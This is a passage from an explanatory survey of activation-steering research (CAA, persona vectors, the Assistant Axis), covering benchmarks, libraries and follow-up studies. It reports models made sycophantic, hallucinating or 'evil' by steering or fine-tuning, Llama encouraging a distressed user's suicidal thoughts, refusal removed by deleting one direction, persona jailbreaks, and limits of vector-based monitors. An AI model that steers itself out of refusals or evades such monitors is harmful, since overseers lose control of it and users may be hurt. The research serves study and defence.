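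*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) set explicit limits on how much steering could lower a model's accuracy on general benchmarks. It covered the original seven behaviours on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. For each behaviour, Raj used one set of questions to choose the layer. The multiplier was the one between −2 and 2 that changed the behaviour most while keeping accuracy within the limits on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). Raj then tested both settings, unchanged, on new questions.

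With two steering directions for each behaviour, there were 56 cases. Where no multiplier was both useful and within the limit, Raj left the model unsteered. A steered case passed if the behaviour still clearly moved the right way on the new questions and all three benchmarks stayed within the limit:

| Allowed loss of accuracy | Cases steered | Cases that passed | Share of steered cases | Share of all 56 cases |
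|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

At the 1-point limit, the change in behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 steered cases, so nearly all the failures were on the benchmarks. Some of these failures may be due to statistical uncertainty, because Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit. If a vector turned 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right on a 1,500-question test, accuracy would not change, but the lower end of the interval would still be about 1 point below zero.

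The changes in behaviour carried over to new questions almost exactly. Across 109 distinct settings, the average gain in probability was 0.125 on the original questions and 0.124 on the new ones, and the gains on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945. Raj also tried random vectors of the same length, vectors built from pairs with shuffled labels, and random vectors adjusted to disturb unrelated prompts as much as the CAA vectors did, and their average effects were close to zero. This is good evidence that CAA finds directions specific to the behaviours and doesn't just disturb the model.

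None of this contradicts Tan and colleagues, because Raj averaged over all the questions for a behaviour, including any on which the vector backfired.

Changing the topic weakened the effect. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language technology and tested them on politics, and vice versa. The model moved in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but the shift was clear in only nine. Vectors that had a clear effect on their own topic typically had a little under half that effect on the other. The hallucination vectors did better on TruthfulQA, where the model moved clearly in the intended direction in seven of eight cases.

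Settings chosen under the 3-point limit also caused damage that the three benchmarks had not shown. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10 points. However, Raj used only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and stronger steering increased this effect.

The free-text results are closest to what the critics had found. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored answers to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4, without a human check on its scores. These are the averages across the four models:

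| Behaviour | Steered away | Not steered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering toward refusal did not increase it, and steering in either direction made hallucination slightly worse. Similarly, in the original free-text tests, sycophancy changed in both directions and refusal hardly changed.

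Llama 3.1 sometimes kept writing until it reached the 4,096-token limit. It did this on seven of the 24 refusal prompts when steered away from refusal, and on five of the 24 hallucination prompts when steered toward hallucination. Raj left these cases out of the scoring, so the averages don't include some of the worst failures.

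## How it was reused in software, replications and persona research

Rimsky and colleagues published their code under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it, and other developers have since built CAA into general steering tools. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used the mean difference in activations to study personas, the characters a language model can adopt. Some of this work builds directly on CAA, and some is closer to activation addition and representation engineering.

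### Software

The original code is public on GitHub as nrimsky/CAA. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a catalogue of Llama software, lists 278 changes to the repository, all from Panickssery's account and the last in May 2024. By June 2026 the repository had 234 stars and 64 forks, or copies made by other users. It is now more a record of the paper than a maintained tool. The code steers a model by replacing its layers with custom versions that can add a vector, so each new type of model needs new custom layers.

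The steering-vectors library avoids this problem. According to its *About* page, it uses hooks, small functions that run whenever a layer produces its output and can alter that output. The same code therefore works on GPT, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and many other models. The user supplies positive and negative prompts, and the documentation's example is a CAA contrast pair about healing crystals. The library takes the mean difference by default, but users can substitute principal component analysis. Its page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, lists the CAA and representation engineering papers as further reading.

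One option in the library deals with the overshooting described earlier. As Steering Vectors' *Advanced usage* page explains, it removes whatever part of the activation already lies along the steering vector before adding the vector:

$$a' = a - \frac{a\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v + v$$

With v = (2, 0), the activations (1, 4) and (5, 4) both become (2, 4), whereas plain addition would leave them as far apart as before.

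IBM's steering toolkit, AISteer360, includes CAA by name and credits all six authors. IBM's tutorial, *Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA)*, builds a vector from 1,000 sycophancy questions and uses it to steer Llama 2 7B Chat, as in the original paper. Users can choose the layer, the multiplier and whether to steer every token or only those after the prompt. The default layer is about 40% of the way through the network, close to layer 13 of 32 in the original tests.

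### Repeating the refusal test on larger models

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, repeated the multiple-choice refusal test on the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. They tried every layer of each model and recorded the largest change in the probability of the refusing answer. Steering worked best at about 40% of the model's depth, but it had less effect on larger models. They summarised the decline with a curve:

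$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

Here x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the largest effect. The curve gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model, so nearly all of the decline is between the 7B and 13B models. The fit is weak evidence for a scaling law, because a curve with three adjustable constants can pass through three such points almost regardless of the true relationship.

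The decline itself agrees with the original results. In Rimsky and colleagues' figures, moving the multiplier from −1 to +1 raised the refusal score by 0.47 on the 7B model but by only 0.30 on the 13B model. The range was also narrower on the larger model for five of the other six behaviours, and the same for the sixth, survival instinct.

Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector's effect because they do more computation after it is added. Alternatively, the vector may have been too small relative to the larger models' activations. The team left scaling up the vector to future work, so their results don't show that larger models are harder to steer when each model is given its best multiplier.

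They also found that steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering toward it at all three model sizes. They argue that chat training had already pushed the models close to the maximum, leaving more room to reduce refusal than to increase it. They tested only refusal, using only answer letters.

### Persona vectors

In August 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and three colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of their paper, concentrates on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The researchers wanted a method that needed only the name of a trait and a description of it, without a ready-made dataset. Their automated pipeline has four steps:

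1. A language model turns the description into opposed instructions, some encouraging the trait and some discouraging it, and writes questions likely to bring it out.
2. The model under study answers the questions in its own words, under both kinds of instruction.
3. Another model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, and the pipeline discards answers that don't fit their instruction.
4. The pipeline averages the activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer, then subtracts the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it.

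Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the last step as

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x\in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x\in D_t^-} h_\ell(x)$$

where D⁺ and D⁻ are the answers with and without trait t, and h is the average activation over an answer's tokens at layer ℓ. The arithmetic comes close to CAA's, but the material is different:

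| | CAA | Persona vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A dataset of two-option questions | A trait and its description |
| Source of the contrast | Two answer letters after the same question | Answers written under opposed instructions |
| Where the activations come from | The answer letter | Every token of the answer |
| Final step | Mean difference | Mean difference |

If every answer in D⁺ has a partner in D⁻, the difference between the two averages equals the average of the paired differences, as in CAA. Filtering can break up the pairs, because a model may refuse to be evil on one question and comply on another, leaving the two sets with different questions. Some of the difference in topic then remains in the vector, whereas CAA uses the same question on both sides of each pair, so the topic cancels.

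Free answers also differ in length, tone and vocabulary, and an average over all their tokens can pick up any of these differences. But this approach avoids the jump from answer letters to prose, which critics of CAA had questioned, because the vector comes from the kind of text a developer wants to change.

The pipeline doesn't seem to need a particular model to write the instructions. *PERSONA* (2026), a later paper with a similar pipeline, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write them and found that steering still worked well with instructions from small open models.

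Anthropic's summary credits the extraction technique to "prior research in the field" without naming CAA. Zeng and colleagues write that Rimsky and colleagues formalised CAA and that Chen's team extended it to persona vectors. This is a fair description of the final step, but persona vectors also draw on representation engineering, which had already compared a model's activations under opposed instructions, such as to be honest or dishonest.

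### What persona vectors are used for

Chen's team tested four uses on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The first was ordinary steering, as in CAA. Adding the sycophancy vector made the models flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector made them invent facts.

The second was monitoring. The researchers measured each activation's projection onto the vector, which is how far the activation extends in the vector's direction. They gave the models system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and the projection just before the answer predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait. Because the prompts were fairly open instructions on how to behave, this is an easier test than detecting a gradual change that nobody asked for.

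The third use was to control what a model learns in training. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault can change its behaviour much more widely. Some of the team's datasets contained only wrong answers to maths questions, and training on them made the models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. Subtracting the persona vectors afterwards reversed the changes but lowered the models' scores on MMLU.

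The team then tried the opposite, adding the unwanted vector during training and removing it afterwards. They call this preventative steering and compare it to a vaccine. Suppose that fitting the training data requires activations to move by 3 units in the evil direction. Normally, training changes the weights until they produce that shift. If the added vector supplies the 3 units, the weights don't need to change to produce them, and the shift disappears when the team removes the vector. In the experiments, this limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so it could miss the kind of damage to mathematics that Raj found with CAA.

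The fourth use was to find harmful training data before training on it. The forum summary of *Persona vectors* defines a "projection difference", which compares the answers in a dataset with those that the model would have written itself:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,\hat y_i)\big]\cdot\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here x is a question, y is the answer in the dataset and ŷ is the model's own answer. If the dataset's answers have an average projection of 5 and the model's own answers average 2, the projection difference is 3. Subtracting the model's own average matters because some questions, such as one about crime, might produce a high "evil" projection whatever the answer.

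The researchers tried this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the examples with the highest projection differences showed more of the trait than models trained on random examples, and those trained on the lowest usually showed less. The pattern held even after a language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Some of the flagged material didn't look harmful, such as romantic role-play, which activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions, which encouraged hallucination.

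Of the four uses, preventative steering and data flagging go furthest beyond the CAA paper. The data experiment is particularly convincing because the researchers made a prediction from the vector and then trained models to check it, though they tested only two fairly small models.

### The Assistant Axis

A trait vector describes one part of a model's character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates chat models' usual helpful assistant character from every other character. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

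To compute the Assistant Axis, researchers drew up 275 roles, from consultant and judge to ghost and trickster. Each model answered 240 questions under five instructions for each role, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed answers that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. The axis is the average for the model's normal answers minus the average for the roles it fully adopted.

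In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis. They moved away from it when users described emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one of these conversations, Llama encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

To prevent this, Lu and colleagues didn't add a constant vector. They set a minimum position on the axis and corrected only the activations that fell below it, a method they call activation capping:

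$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 2, an activation at 5 stays where it is, and one at −1 moves up to 2. CAA with a vector of length 3 would also move the second from −1 to 2, but it would needlessly move the first from 5 to 8.

The team set the minimum at the 25th percentile of positions across 912,000 answers, which was close to the average for normal assistant answers. One layer wasn't enough, so they capped eight layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. They tested 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to play a harmful character. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the team replayed the conversation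 with the distressed user, Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

Without capping, these jailbreaks worked between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so at least a quarter would still work after a 60% reduction. The researchers also chose the layers and the minimum using the same tests they reported, which may inflate the result. None of the models they tested was among the most capable at the time.

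Lu and colleagues describe CAA as an extension of activation addition, and capping as an adaptation of this earlier work. They also cite two later papers that Panickssery co-wrote on directions in activations. In one, Arditi, Panickssery and others found that removing a single direction could stop a model from refusing requests. In the other, Christopher Ackerman and Panickssery found a vector in Llama 3 8B Instruct that could make the model claim or deny having written a text.

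These directions appear to exist at least partly before chat training. Gemma's base model had almost the same main directions of variation between roles as its chat version. Similarly, CAA vectors from the Llama 2 base model had steered the chat model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows four traits, including sycophancy, through earlier stages of training and finds the vectors useful there too. Its authors caution that a persona vector summarises what a model represents but doesn't fully explain the mechanism.

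### Role vectors against CAA

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested whether role vectors for a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate could reduce sycophancy as effectively as a CAA vector built for that purpose. They made the CAA vector from about 2,000 contrast pairs and took the role vectors from Lu's collection, which was not designed with sycophancy in mind.

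The three role vectors averaged 68% of CAA's effect on Gemma 2 27B and 98% on Qwen 3 32B, in a test of 300 philosophy questions that each included the user's opinion. The effect was the change in the model's preference for the answer that agreed with the user.

Random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, which makes the Qwen figure less impressive. The role vectors did better than the average random vector by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations. The same was true of CAA, so some of its effect on Qwen may come from disturbing the model in any direction. On Gemma, where random vectors had little effect, the role vectors were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average.

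The role vectors were nearly at right angles to the CAA vector. Their cosine similarity to it, which would be 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, always had an absolute value below 0.17. Since quite different vectors can have a similar effect, a vector that reduces sycophancy is not necessarily the model's only representation of it.

A role's name also did not reliably predict how its vector would affect sycophancy. Vectors for a scientist and a contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma when added, but in Qwen only when subtracted. Using role vectors meant Kelkar's team did not have to build a sycophancy vector, but they still had to collect sycophancy questions to choose each multiplier.

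### An audit of 53 traits

Zeng and colleagues used persona vectors to find out which traits a model already shows and which steering can bring out. In July 2026 they reported on 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with a judge model scoring each trait from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with it, and steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. They called the rest intractable, including traits for which the model wouldn't produce examples.

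| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 5 |

The second row leaves out the "evil" trait because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples the pipeline needed. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the model did affect the original, so a refusal at this stage doesn't prove that the model lacks an "evil" direction.

Exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy were among the easiest traits to increase. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models and hardly changed. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mostly brings out departures from a model's trained defaults. This result is partly due to the scale, since a trait that already scores 95 can't rise by more than 5 points. The team didn't systematically subtract the vectors, which would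 have shown whether the natural traits could be reduced. They also didn't compare the persona vectors with random ones, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers.

They then added two vectors at once to Qwen, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Both traits remained strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both weakened substantially in 40. Those 40 were all among the 120 pairs in which both traits were steerable, so two vectors that work separately may not work together.

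### When the model plays another character

Researchers usually build these vectors while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tests whether the vectors still apply under other personas by extracting them again from models instructed to adopt various personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also corresponded to differences in how well the vectors steered the model and detected the trait.

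This extends the problem Tan and colleagues found, that CAA vectors became weaker on average when the prompt changed. It matters most for monitoring, because a developer checking whether a model has left its assistant persona would be relying on a vector built while the model was in that persona.

A vector can still work outside the assistant persona. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a vector trained to predict which of two tasks the normal assistant would prefer. The paper used it to steer the model under six personas, pushing the model's activations one way for the first task and the opposite way for the second. Across the range of multipliers, the probability that the model chose the favoured task rose from about 5% to 95% on average, and by at least 81 percentage points for every persona.

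In free text, however, the same vector could make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. The paper acknowledges that the vector may track how closely the model follows its persona instructions rather than what the model prefers. If so, adding it would strengthen whatever persona the model was given, whether helpful or harmful.
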